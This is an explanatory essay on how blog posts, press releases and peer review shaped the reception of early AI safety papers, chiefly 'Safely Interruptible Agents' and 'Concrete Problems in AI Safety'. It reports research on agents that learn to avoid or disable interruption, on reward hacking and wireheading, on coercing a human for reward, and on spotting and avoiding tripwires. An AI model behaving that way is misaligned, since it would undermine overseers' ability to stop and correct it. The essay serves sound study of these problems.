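# Company blog posts and the credibility of early AI safety papers, 2016 to 2018

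## How a safety paper could be published in 2016

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing unintended harm. Before 2016, some of its best-known writers, such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, worked outside machine learning, the study of programs that learn from data. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers at Google, OpenAI and DeepMind wrote technical papers on the subject, and their employers presented several of them on their company blogs. A post could reach journalists and students on the day the paper came out. Peer review, in which independent researchers advise a conference or journal whether to accept a paper, took months, and one of the most prominent safety papers came out without it. Whether the posts did more than the reviews to make safety research respectable depends on what each could do for a paper and whose opinion is considered.

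### The organisations

Google Brain was a machine learning research team inside Google. DeepMind was a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for a reported £400 million (Business Insider). OpenAI was a young nonprofit in San Francisco. Dario Amodei, one of its researchers, said in an interview that it had about 55 staff and that its main donors were Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dustin Moskovitz (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). Its safety team was then Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join.

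The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, worked on the mathematics of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines an AGI as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks.

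Institutes and companies were closely connected. Stuart Armstrong listed both FHI and MIRI as his affiliations on a paper he wrote with a DeepMind researcher. Amodei moved from Google Brain to OpenAI in the summer of 2016, within weeks of publishing a paper with authors from both.

### Why the subject seemed too vague to work on

Many machine learning researchers in 2016 did not want to discuss the long-term risks of AI. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks, watched all four of that summer's White House symposia on AI. In the introduction to an interview with Amodei, Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalled that speakers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then described their own research in terms of control, transparency and bias. She also cited Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, who likened worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation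 on Mars.

Amodei's explanation was that the people who did discuss the risks gave researchers nothing to do. He told Wiblin that they talked about AGI very abstractly, using ideas such as a machine's utility function (a rule that ranks outcomes by number) and the incentives that would follow from it, and left many assumptions unstated. A researcher training a speech recogniser could change the program and measure the error rate, but nobody could run that kind of test on a machine that did not exist. He also thought that his colleagues largely took "AI safety" to mean a fear of machines rising up against their makers, and that they worried about feeding that fear.

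*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, argued that extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". The researchers had a reason to call earlier work vague, since they were offering a replacement for it. But people with no stake in the paper were also reluctant to dwell on such scenarios, sometimes for different reasons. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American in *AI Is Not out to Get Us* that existential risks were decades if not centuries away, and that talk of them should not distract from jobs and weapons. He had asked fellows of the field's main American association when a computer would be broadly as smart as people. None expected it within ten years, and a quarter answered "never".

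A well-chosen experiment can answer the objection that safety work is too vague, because it gives other researchers something to repeat and improve. It does little to answer the separate objection that the work is too remote. Amodei said in 2017 that even at OpenAI, many colleagues cared about safety in the long run but doubted that anyone could do concrete work on it yet. Some of them saw his team's experiments as ordinary machine learning with no clear link to AGI.

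### Reinforcement learning and the cleaning robot

Much of the work in these papers concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The rule that determines the reward is called the reward function. Amodei and colleagues use an office-cleaning robot as their running example. To use invented figures, suppose the robot loses one point a minute for every mess its camera shows, and there are ten messes that each take a minute to clear. If the robot cleans, it loses ten points in the first minute, nine in the second and so on, 55 in all. If it switches off its camera at the start, it loses none. A learning program that has tried both will come to choose the second, because it learns only from the score. The designer wanted a clean office but wrote a rule about visible mess, which the robot can satisfy without cleaning.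 Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward function. It requires neither malice nor superhuman intelligence, which made the example useful with an audience tired of hearing about robot uprisings.

### Five ways to publish

Computer scientists publish mainly at refereed conferences, so a conference was the established route for a safety paper. Neural Information Processing Systems, then abbreviated NIPS, was one of the leading conferences in machine learning. The NIPS (2016) timetable set a submission deadline of May 20, gave authors five days in July to answer their reviewers, and opened the meeting on December 5, more than six months after the deadline. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) describes the review. Most of the 2,425 submissions went to six reviewers,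 who scored each paper from 1 to 5 on technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity. Area chairs, senior researchers who each handled some 20 to 30 papers, then made the decisions in pairs, accepting 568 papers, fewer than one in four. Authors and reviewers did not learn each other's names, though the area chairs knew both.

Smaller conferences could be quicker. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) closed submissions on March 1, 2016, and promised authors an answer on May 6, according to UAI's *Call for Papers* (2016). Its reviewing was also double blind. But a paper finished in late June had missed the UAI deadline by almost four months and the NIPS deadline by one, and a rejected paper had to wait for another conference's deadline. Sutton and Gong (2017) report that researchers called this cycle "conference ping-pong", and suggest that groundbreaking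 papers may be especially prone to it because reviewers find them harder to understand.

Authors who did not want to wait could post a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review, on the arXiv server. Posting took days. arXiv's current schedule, described in *Availability of submissions*, collects papers in batches, typically a day's worth, and moderation may delay them. The moderators are volunteers who know the field, but according to *Volunteer Moderators* they make only quick checks that a paper is in the right subject area and likely to interest professional researchers, and do not referee it.

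A preprint carried little stigma in machine learning. Sutton and Gong checked arXiv for the papers of 63 selective computer science conferences and found over 60 percent of the machine learning papers there. Of the 427 papers that the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted in 2017, 204 were on arXiv before the conference announced its decision. These figures show that an unreviewed paper on arXiv was normal in 2016. They cover only papers that reviewers eventually accepted, so we cannot infer from them how the field treated a preprint that never went to a conference. The Decoder reported in 2025 that arXiv would start requiring computer science review articles and position papers to pass peer review first. In the interview that Conn introduced, Amodei described *Concrete Problems* as part literature review and part agenda for future work, so under the later rule it might not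 have appeared when it did.

A company could publish on its own website as quickly as on arXiv, and in a form that was easier to read. OpenAI announced "today's paper" in its post *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), dated June 21. Google's post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), is dated June 22. Employees wrote these posts, and their employers published them without an outside referee, adding the company's name and readership.

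A company's name could also interfere with review. NIPS's *Author / Submission / Reviewer Instructions* (2016) required authors to remove every sign of their identity from a submission, but allowed them to submit work already on arXiv under their names. A reviewer who had seen the preprint, or a company post about it, knew whose work it was. Some communities tried to limit this problem. Sutton and Gong note that PLDI, a programming languages conference, discouraged authors from publicising their papers on social media during review.

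University and institute press offices usually issued releases soon after the research they described. UAI was due to notify authors on May 6, 2016. On June 1 MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced that the conference would publish "Safely Interruptible Agents", the paper Armstrong had written with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. A news item from the Oxford Martin School, *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016), came out on June 8, before the meeting opened on June 25. The release was not refereed, although the paper it described had already passed review. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford Martin School and the university, in Pickles's *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer*, all placed the conference in New York City, but UAI's call for papers placed it in Jersey City, New Jersey. The error is harmless,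 and it is the kind that spreads when one office reuses another's text.

The last route was a forum post, which an author could put up within minutes of finishing it. Any checking came afterwards, from whoever chose to comment. People around MIRI treated such posts as research. The Future of Life Institute's copy of *MIRI's June 2016 Newsletter* (2016) lists two new pieces from a specialist forum under "Research updates", next to the interruptibility paper. Few people outside that circle would have counted these posts as publications.

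### Attention, credibility and soundness

These routes could change a paper's standing in different respects. Attention is how many people see or mention a paper, whatever they think of it. Credibility is how seriously a given audience takes the paper or its authors, and it can differ between audiences. Soundness is whether the claims hold up when someone checks them.

Suppose a lab announces a training method that stops cleaning robots from switching off their cameras. Newspapers embed the charming video from the companion post, and a million people watch it. The paper now has attention, but it has no credibility with robotics researchers, who open it, find that the method was tested only in a single simulated room, and go back to their own work. Some months later, a student reruns the code and discovers that the simulator restarted the camera whenever the robot switched it off. The robot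 had never been able to do what the method was supposed to prevent, so the paper was unsound from the start, and the publicity had not exposed the flaw.

If the same paper passed conference review before the video appeared, the researchers who were unimpressed would probably read it more patiently and find it more credible. The fault in the simulator might well remain, because NIPS let authors submit source code as supplementary material, but its reviewers could judge a submission on the paper alone.

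### The papers and their dates

The table covers June 2016 to December 2017. One entry, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), was itself a post, about a game-playing program that exploited its reward function. Another, "Inverse Reward Design", came mainly from Berkeley, with one author at OpenAI. Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI announced it in a post dated December 10, 2017 (CHAI, 2017), but the post refers to the conference as having taken place "last December", so the text may have been written after that date.

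| Date | Labs involved | Companion post or press release | Peer-reviewed venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2016: "Safely Interruptible Agents" | DeepMind, with FHI and MIRI | MIRI post, June 1; FHI press release; Oxford Martin School news item, June 8 | UAI 2016 |
| June 21, 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Google Brain and OpenAI, with Stanford and Berkeley | OpenAI post, June 21; Google post, June 22 | None; preprint |
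| December 21, 2016: *Faulty reward functions in the wild* | OpenAI | The post is the publication | None |
| June 2017: "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" | OpenAI and DeepMind | One post from each lab | NIPS 2017 |
| December 2017: "Inverse Reward Design" | OpenAI (one author), with Berkeley | CHAI post, labelled December 10 | NIPS 2017 |

The order of peer review and publicity differed from paper to paper. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) had a place at UAI before any institute announced it. The human-preferences paper reached the public in June 2017 and its conference in December. Google's own publications page lists *Concrete Problems*, by Amodei and colleagues, as a preprint and gives no venue, so there was no referees' decision to wait for.

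## A reviewed paper and the "kill switch" headlines, June 2016

UAI had already accepted "Safely Interruptible Agents" when reporters found it in the first days of June 2016. The paper, by Orseau and Armstrong, consists of definitions and proofs about what happens to a learning program when people keep stopping it. Many reports described a kill switch for rogue AI. A small example is enough to show what the paper proved and how far those reports strayed from it.

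### How a robot learns to avoid interruption

Orseau and Armstrong begin with a robot in a warehouse. It earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, because carrying matters more. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing for the trip. If we count one reward per job, carrying earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting earns. A robot that learns from its rewards will therefore come to stay indoors. The operator never meant to discourage it from going out, but the learning program treats the interruptions as part of the task.

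A robot with more options might learn to disable the button that stops it, for the same reason. If interruptions raised its score, it might learn to provoke them.

The cleaning robot that switched off its camera was exploiting a badly written reward function. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct, and ask how to keep the operator's interventions from distorting what the robot learns. They warn that the seemingly easy fix of deleting interrupted episodes from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias. In 2015, Armstrong had proposed giving the agent a compensating reward for a single interruption. The new paper covers repeated interruptions, and treats each as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, imposed from outside, rather than as an event in the world that the agent should learn to predict.

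### What "safely interruptible" means

An interruption scheme has three parts. The first is a rule for when to interrupt, for example when the robot nears a cliff or when an operator sends a signal. The second is an interruption policy, the behaviour that temporarily replaces the agent's own, such as stepping back or standing still. The third is θ, the probability that the agent obeys once someone has pressed the button.

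During learning, θ has to stay below 1 so that the agent ignores some presses. If the operator always stopped the robot at the same spot, it would never find out what lay beyond and might never learn the best behaviour. θ must also rise towards 1 as learning goes on. "Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that one sufficient schedule, with its constant set to 1, is θ = 1 − 1/√n after n visits to a state. The agent then ignores one press in ten at the hundredth visit and one in a hundred at the ten-thousandth. A smaller constant would reduce the number of ignored presses but slow down exploration. Either way, the button is too unreliable for emergencies early in training.

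The definition starts from the situation the agent has reached, after any interruptions, and assumes that nobody ever interrupts again. It measures the gap between the reward the best possible policy would collect from there and the reward the agent's own policy would collect. The agent is safely interruptible if, for any rule about when to interrupt and any interruption policy, some schedule for θ makes this gap shrink to zero. A weaker version of the definition requires only the gap's average over time to shrink to zero.

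In other words, the agent must end up acting as if nobody will interrupt it again. The press release from the Future of Humanity Institute explained why with the example of a Mars rover. Engineers who train the rover on Earth will shut it down and carry it back whenever it strays out of bounds. Nobody can do that on Mars, so the rover should not have learned to count on it.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

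The paper's counterexample has two states, which we can picture as rooms. In the first room, action *a* earns a reward of 1 and leads to the second room, while action *b* earns 0.9 and keeps the agent where it is. In the second room, *a* again earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take *b*, which earns 0. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward.

Without interruptions, always choosing *a* is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2 in total. Always choosing *b* is worth 0.9 times as much, or 1.8. If interruptions take effect half the time in the second room, the second step earns 0.5 on average instead of 1, which adds only 0.25 to the total because it comes one step later. Even if nobody interrupts the agent after that, the later steps add another 0.5, for a total of 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 from staying in the first room. An agent that maximises the reward it actually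 gets will therefore always choose *b* and never enter the room where people can stop it. This agent is not safely interruptible, because if the interruptions then ended, it would keep choosing *b* and collect 1.8 instead of 2.

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. After each step, both move the entry for the action just taken towards a target, which in this example is the reward received plus half the value of the next action. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes next, while Q-learning uses the highest value in the table for that next state, even if the agent then takes a different action.

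Suppose the table already holds the correct values for a world without interruptions. In the second room, *a* is worth 2 and *b* is worth 1, because *b* earns nothing immediately and the 2 still to come counts for half. The agent takes *a* in the first room and arrives in the second, where the operator forces it to take *b*.

| | Target for *a* in the first room, after an interruption | Target without an interruption | Average if half the visits bring an interruption |
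|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sarsa | 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 2 | 1.75 |

Sarsa's estimate for *a* therefore gradually falls below the 1.8 that the agent can get by staying put, and the agent learns to avoid the second room. Q-learning's estimate does not change. Q-learning does learn from the forced step that *b* earns nothing in the second room, but that is true whether or not anyone is interrupting.

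Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has the property in general, provided it keeps exploring, and that Sarsa lacks it. They fix Sarsa with a small change: the agent computes its target using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the operator forced on it. In the example, that action would nearly always be *a*, and the target would return to 2.

### Where the proofs stop

"Safely Interruptible Agents" contains no experiments. Its results concern the limit of endless learning, so they don't guarantee how an agent will behave after any given number of steps. For Q-learning and Sarsa, the results also assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible mistakes. The paper's example of a robot at the edge of a cliff fits this assumption only if someone can put the robot back after a fall. The paper says it is unclear whether all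 algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible, and gives policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly, as a doubtful case. Planned interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every day, may need a completely different solution, because the agent should prepare for them.

One theorem comes closer to the machines that worried the newspapers. Bostrom and others had argued that a superintelligent agent might resist being shut down because a shutdown would cost it reward. As a counterexample, Orseau and Armstrong took an idealised agent that learns to behave optimally in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, and proved that a modified version meets the weaker definition. No computer can run this agent. Within the framework, it also cannot edit its own program, so it could interfere with the signal that calls for an interruption but not with the code that responds to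 it.

The proofs also cover only one learner at a time. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes the wheel and brakes, which slows both cars, but he does not dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, accepting a small penalty, because Adam then never brakes. According to El Mhamdi and colleagues, this could happen even if each car ran a learning algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own. They recovered a multi-agent version of the guarantee for agents that can all see one another's actions. Agents that see only their own actions also need to detect interruptions and discard the affected observations.

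### From MIRI's website to the newspapers

The paper reached the press through MIRI. In a June 1 post, MIRI reproduced the abstract and accurately explained the result, which is that an agent should act as though it will not be interrupted again, even after being interrupted. MIRI also described interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one part of corrigibility, its term for a machine's readiness to let its makers correct or replace it.

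Business Insider's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* said the paper had appeared on MIRI's website. The reporter could not reach the researchers and seems to have worked from the PDF, since every quotation about the research comes from its abstract or conclusion. The article credited the paper to Orseau, Armstrong "and several others", although the paper has only two authors. Gizmodo's *Google Doesn’t Want to Accidentally Make Skynet* cited MIRI's site "via Business Insider". By June 4 the story had reached Android Authority, a site about mobile phones, whose *Google making it possible to securely stop AI robots from causing harm* (2016) called the system "a kill switch of sorts".

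The earliest dated item from Oxford, by the Oxford Martin School, came out four days after that. The Future of Humanity Institute's release is undated, but it was out by June 12, when MIRI's newsletter linked to it. The release does not contain the words "big red button" or "kill switch". It said that wherever an emergency "off" mechanism makes sense, so does ensuring that the agent does not learn to plan around it. That sentence would have corrected most of the headlines if their writers had seen it in time. To recommend the work, the release called UAI one of the most prestigious conferences in machine learning and quoted Armstrong as saying that DeepMind "remains at the cutting edge" of AI safety. The university's shorter version, by Pickles, left out the Mars rover and kept a quotation about taking control of a misbehaving robot.

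DeepMind seems to have published nothing to explain the paper, although the paper carried its name. Google DeepMind's online archive of 2016 blog posts includes items on speech synthesis and on cooling Google's data centres, and the oldest entries listed are about its work in health care. None of them presents "Safely Interruptible Agents". A post might have disappeared since, but Business Insider and Gizmodo both pointed their readers to MIRI's site, which would have been a strange choice if DeepMind had offered its own page. The headlines still credited Google, although one of the two authors worked in Oxford.

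### The headlines beside the proofs

Business Insider reported in its headline that Google was developing a button. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the button exists and study how it affects learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues called the press's description misleading, writing that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge".

ITPro's *Google's big red button should stop AI becoming too powerful* opened by saying that the button was meant to keep AI from becoming intelligent enough to rule over the human race. The paper's theorems don't limit what an agent can learn, and an agent counts as safely interruptible only if its behaviour ends up as good as the best behaviour possible.

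TechRadar's *Don't panic* reported that Google was "building a 'kill switch' for dangerous AI". The researchers had built nothing, and the interruptions they study can be brief, with the agent carrying on afterwards. Real kill switches act on a system from outside. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs for its task, and a proposal for chips that will not run without authorisation. Neither changes how a system learns, which is what the 2016 paper is about.

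Newsweek made the largest claim, that the paper's methods "could one day save the world". Its reporter linked the story to Elon Musk, who had told a conference the week before that only one company's AI worried him. He seemed to mean Google. Worries about AI were already in the news, which probably explains some of the attention that might otherwise be credited to DeepMind's name.

Some of the articles were better than their headlines. Gizmodo's reporter mentioned Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, but admitted that the paper "doesn't get nearly so apocalyptic". The World Economic Forum's *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) correctly explained that a machine may learn to avoid interruptions that cost it reward. Popular Science's *Google Considers Making A “Big Red Button” To Stop Dangerous A.I* warned that the method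 would work only in very specific scenarios, and that a superintelligent machine could probably read the study and remove the mechanism. The theorems do not cover that case, because they assume an agent that cannot edit its own program.

The most careful report was eWeek's *Google, Oxford Researchers Study Way to Stop AI Systems From Misbehaving* (2016). It retold the warehouse example and quoted MIRI's post at some length, so an explanatory post did help at least one journalist. But it also introduced a new mistake by reporting that Orseau and Armstrong had found a way to design a system that recognises its own flaws and helps people fix them. That was MIRI's description of a corrigible agent, and MIRI had said that interruptibility covers only part of it. The reporter mistook MIRI's larger hope for the paper's result, and readers could not have told the two apart from the article alone.

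### The authors' phrase and the referees' approval

The term "kill switch" appears nowhere in the paper, but the big red button is in its abstract. According to the abstract's second sentence, an operator may need "to press the big red button" to stop a harmful sequence of actions. Business Insider, Newsweek and ITPro all quoted that sentence, and a reader who stopped there would reasonably conclude that the paper was about a button. The problem the paper addresses is in the next sentence, in a clause about what the agent "may learn in the long run", and is harder to illustrate.

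Orseau's own explanation was also easy to dramatize. In a fuller version of Business Insider's article, which the World Economic Forum republished as *What if robots decide they want to take control?*, he wrote that the framework lets a supervisor take control of the agent and "make it believe" that it chooses to shut itself down. Popular Science likewise wrote that the machine "would need to be tricked". Q-learning and Sarsa use only a table of numbers and a rule for which action to count, and involve no beliefs of this kind.

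Business Insider's fuller version, unlike the earlier one, called the paper "peer-reviewed" and said that it would appear at UAI. Newsweek also used the word "peer-reviewed", perhaps borrowing it from Business Insider. Business Insider added the referees' approval to a story it had already written, which suggests that review gave the paper some credibility with reporters. Review did not make them more careful, though. The fuller version still credited the paper to "several others", and the claim about saving the world appeared in Newsweek two paragraphs after the mention of review. A Newsweek reader could easily have thought that the referees had approved a defence against the end of humanity, when they had approved a definition and some proofs.

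In its June 12 newsletter, as kept by the Future of Life Institute, MIRI wrote that the paper had received "(often hyperbolic) coverage" and linked to Business Insider, Motherboard, Newsweek, Gizmodo, BBC News, eWeek and Computerworld. It did not say which of the seven it considered hyperbolic.

Other researchers were able to use the paper despite the coverage. El Mhamdi and colleagues at EPFL in Switzerland kept its definition for one agent, showed why it failed for several, and published a replacement at NIPS in 2017. Their university's announcement, EcoCloud's *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility* (2017), correctly said that the difficulty lies in how interruptions bias learning, but it dated Google's "big red button" to 2014, two years before the original paper appeared. Arnold and Scheutz at Tufts University also used the phrase in their title, *The "big red button" is too late*. They accurately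 described the idea as interrupting a system without teaching it to see interruption as a threat, and argued for a different approach.

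## How Google and OpenAI presented Concrete Problems in AI Safety

On June 21, 2016, less than three weeks after the first "kill switch" headlines, Amodei, Olah and four co-authors put *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on arXiv. This time the companies published their own explanations promptly, OpenAI on the same day and Google on June 22. The paper describes five problems, reviews earlier work and suggests research directions. It contains no theorems or experiments, so the posts mainly had to explain a way of thinking about AI safety.

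### Accidents and their causes

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a real-world AI system, such as a robot that has been given the wrong goal. A criminal who trains a program to break into websites intends the harm, so they list such abuse separately, along with privacy, fairness and security. In a joint interview with Amodei for the Future of Life Institute (2016), Seth Baum, who works on AI risk and policy, asked whether the law should hold the company or the programmers liable for an accident when neither wanted the harm.

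"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts its five problems by cause. Training pushes a system to satisfy an objective function, which in reinforcement learning is the reward function. A designer may write the wrong objective, which can lead the system to cause harmful side effects or hack its reward. Or the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, which is the problem of scalable oversight. Even with a good objective, learning can go wrong because the system tries something dangerous while exploring or because it later meets conditions unlike those it trained in (distributional shift).

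A cleaning robot that earns points only for speed can cause side effects. If a vase stands on the shortest route to the next mess, the robot learns to break it, because a detour takes a second longer and breaking the vase loses no points. The designer can add a penalty for disturbing the surroundings, but cleaning also disturbs them, so someone has to define which changes count. The researchers suggest starting with a simulated world in which a program has to move a block among many vases, without any instruction to avoid breaking them. The vases would stand in new places each time, so the program could not succeed by memorising one layout.

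"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes several causes of reward hacking, the problem illustrated by the robot that switched off its camera. A designer might notice that offices get cleaner as the robot uses more bleach, and reward it for using bleach. The robot could then pour bleach down the drain. An agent might also tamper with the sensor or circuit that computes its reward, which researchers call wireheading. Amodei and colleagues attribute such cases to general causes, such as a robot's partial view of the office, and not just to careless designers. They argue that research on these causes may help more than correcting one bad rule at a time. They admit that their remedies are partial. A cap on the reward would discourage strange schemes for very high scores, but it would not stop a robot from switching off its camera, because that would still earn the ordinary score for a clean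 room.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates the problem of oversight with an agent that cleans an office. The best judge of its work might be a user who has inspected the office for several hours, but nobody can do that after every training run. The researchers propose showing the agent its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, while judging it on all of them. The agent would have to find signals that are easier to get, first by asking the user whether the room is clean and later by looking for visible dirt, and learn when those signals mislead. As a first experiment, the researchers suggest showing a program its reward on a random 10 percent of its attempts to balance a pole on a moving cart, and testing whether it learns nearly as well as it would with all of them.

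*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes safe exploration as arguably the most studied of its five problems. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Such rules work as long as engineers can list the dangers in advance, but a program that runs a power grid could fail in too many ways to list. The researchers discuss letting such a program practise in simulation, or confining it to situations it can recover from even after its worst action.

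Some of the researchers knew distributional shift from their own work on speech recognition. A system trained on clear recordings does badly on noisy ones, yet is often highly confident in its wrong answers. A cleaning robot trained in a factory might likewise use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. Amodei and colleagues call for a system that usually performs well in new conditions and can detect when it is performing badly. They suggest testing whether a speech recogniser can report its confidence accurately on accented speech, even if its transcriptions are poor.

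### Six authors and no referees

Amodei, Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford. The paper lists the sixth author, Paul Christiano, under Berkeley, but he did some of his work on it at OpenAI and wrote OpenAI's companion post with Greg Brockman, who was not an author. Amodei was about to join OpenAI too, so the group was more closely connected than the title page's list of four institutions suggests.

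"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" apparently never appeared at a conference or in a journal. Its arXiv entry lists 29 pages, a single revision on July 25, 2016, and no venue. When the blogger Adrian Colyer summarised the paper for software engineers in November 2017, he still cited it as "arXiv 2016".

Many people had read or discussed the paper before publication, though. The acknowledgements thank nine people for detailed feedback, including Shane Legg of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Orseau, and another twenty for discussions and comments. Years later Anthropic, an AI company that Amodei and Olah helped found, published a conversation among its founders, one of whom remembered talking to 20 researchers at Brain "to build support for publishing the paper". Some of these readers were probably as expert as any referee. But the authors chose them and knew who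 they were, and the readers could not reject the paper the way a conference's reviewers could have.

### Two posts about the same five problems

Olah's post for Google and the OpenAI post both describe all five problems, but with different examples. The table lists the problems in the paper's order, and the last column gives each problem's position in OpenAI's post.

| Problem | Cause, in the paper | Olah's example for Google | OpenAI's example |
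|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Wrong objective | A cleaning robot knocks over a vase to save time | A robot moves an object without breaking anything (third) |
| Reward hacking | Wrong objective | The robot covers messes with something it can't see through | An agent avoids looking for dirty surfaces, or makes new ones to clean (fourth) |
| Scalable oversight | Objective too costly to check often | A system has to use human feedback well, because asking too often would annoy people | An agent tries to please a user who rarely comments on the room (fifth) |
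| Safe exploration | Learning process | The robot tries out mopping methods but keeps the wet mop away from electrical outlets | An agent learns its way around without ever falling off a ledge (first) |
| Distributional shift | Learning process | Habits learned on a factory floor may be unsafe in an office | An image classifier shows suitable doubt about unfamiliar kinds of images (second) |

Olah kept the paper's order but left out its sorting by cause, so his post presents five separate problems and doesn't explain why reward hacking comes next to side effects. Christiano and Brockman also left out the sorting, and they changed the order without explanation. They moved whole groups, so problems with the same cause are still together. Their list opens with safe exploration, which already had a large research literature, and puts reward hacking fourth, so a machine learning researcher who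 distrusted the subject would have met familiar work first.

Olah's post names the cleaning robot in three of its five examples, each a scene that a reader can picture without knowing any machine learning. OpenAI's post mentions cleaning in two examples but never uses the words "cleaning robot", and its examples include more detail about the technical difficulty. In the side-effects example, Christiano and Brockman added that the robot should avoid side effects "without manually programming a separate penalty for each possible bad behavior". That condition makes the problem hard, since anyone can forbid a robot to break one particular vase. Olah's version omits it, so a reader could fairly wonder why Google did not just program the robot to avoid the vase.

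Both posts leave out the paper's technical proposals, including the experiments with the world of vases, the reward shown on a tenth of the attempts and the accented speech. This is a large omission, because the experiments were the paper's best answer to the complaint that safety research gave people nothing to do. Christiano and Brockman partly made up for it by mentioning that some of the problems were already being added to OpenAI Gym, the organisation's free toolkit for testing reinforcement learning programs. Olah referred readers to the paper for "more technical detail".

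### "Minor issues today"

Olah told Google's readers that the five problems were "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". This reflects only the reassuring part of the paper's assessment. Amodei and colleagues wrote that in relatively simple systems, reward hacking may not occur, or designers may correct it without much harm. In the same paragraph, however, they wrote that learning programs already exploit glitches to win video games, and that even in existing systems such problems can take substantial engineering work and often go undetected. In their conclusion, they described small accidents in industrial and medical systems as "a very concrete threat".

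Google had a commercial interest in calling the problems minor, and its post opens with the belief that AI is likely to be "overwhelmingly useful and beneficial". But a researcher could sincerely have called them minor in 2016, when a program that cheated at a video game harmed nobody. The OpenAI post describes the problems as "very practical" without rating how serious they were at the time.

The posts also differ in how they describe earlier work. Olah wrote that "most previous discussion has been very hypothetical and speculative", which is close to the complaint about extreme scenarios in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Christiano and Brockman described a growing interest in safety among machine learning researchers, gave the paper by Orseau and Armstrong as an example, and criticised nobody. They were responding to the doubts of many researchers who, they wrote, "have wondered just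 how much safety research can be done today".

Christiano and Brockman also admitted that many of the problems "are not new", and said that the paper's contribution was to explore them in cutting-edge systems. Olah similarly wrote near the end of his post that the machine learning community had already thought "quite a bit" about most of them. His two statements are compatible if the speculative discussion was public and the careful thinking went on inside the field. But that division is less clear in the paper, which drew on informal writing itself. According to a footnote, its discussion of learning from scarce rewards draws heavily on an informal essay that one of its authors had published on Medium. Its acknowledged inspirations also include informal writing on AI safety by two of its authors. So at least one of the paper's most concrete proposals appeared first on a blog, then in a preprint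 that had not been peer reviewed, and then in simplified form on a company's blog.

Both posts emphasised collaboration. Olah named all four institutions in his first paragraph and ended by calling for "rigorous, open, cross-institution work". Christiano and Brockman said they were particularly excited by the joint authorship, and invited readers to propose further papers. This was useful publicity for a subject that some researchers found embarrassing. A sceptic could dismiss one company's worries as public relations, but would find that harder when researchers from two universities and a nonprofit had co-written the paper.

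### Long-term risk

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses long-term danger more than either post does. In a section on related efforts, Amodei and colleagues describe a "futurist community" concerned with superintelligent AI, cite Bostrom, and credit MIRI with earlier work on problems such as wireheading, "albeit at a more philosophical level". They present their approach as useful against "potential risks, both short- and long-term". In the conclusion, they write that the risk of larger accidents is harder to gauge than the risk of small ones, but that it is prudent to develop an approach that will still apply as systems become more powerful.

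Some of the paper's technical pages go further. The researchers warn that an agent whose reward comes from a person may have an incentive to coerce or harm that person to get more of it. They also consider planting a loophole in a system as a trip wire, so that an agent that used it would set off an alarm and stop. They add that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trap and avoid it while causing harm in less obvious ways. These fears resemble those of people worried about superintelligence, and the paper includes them among practical suggestions for engineers.

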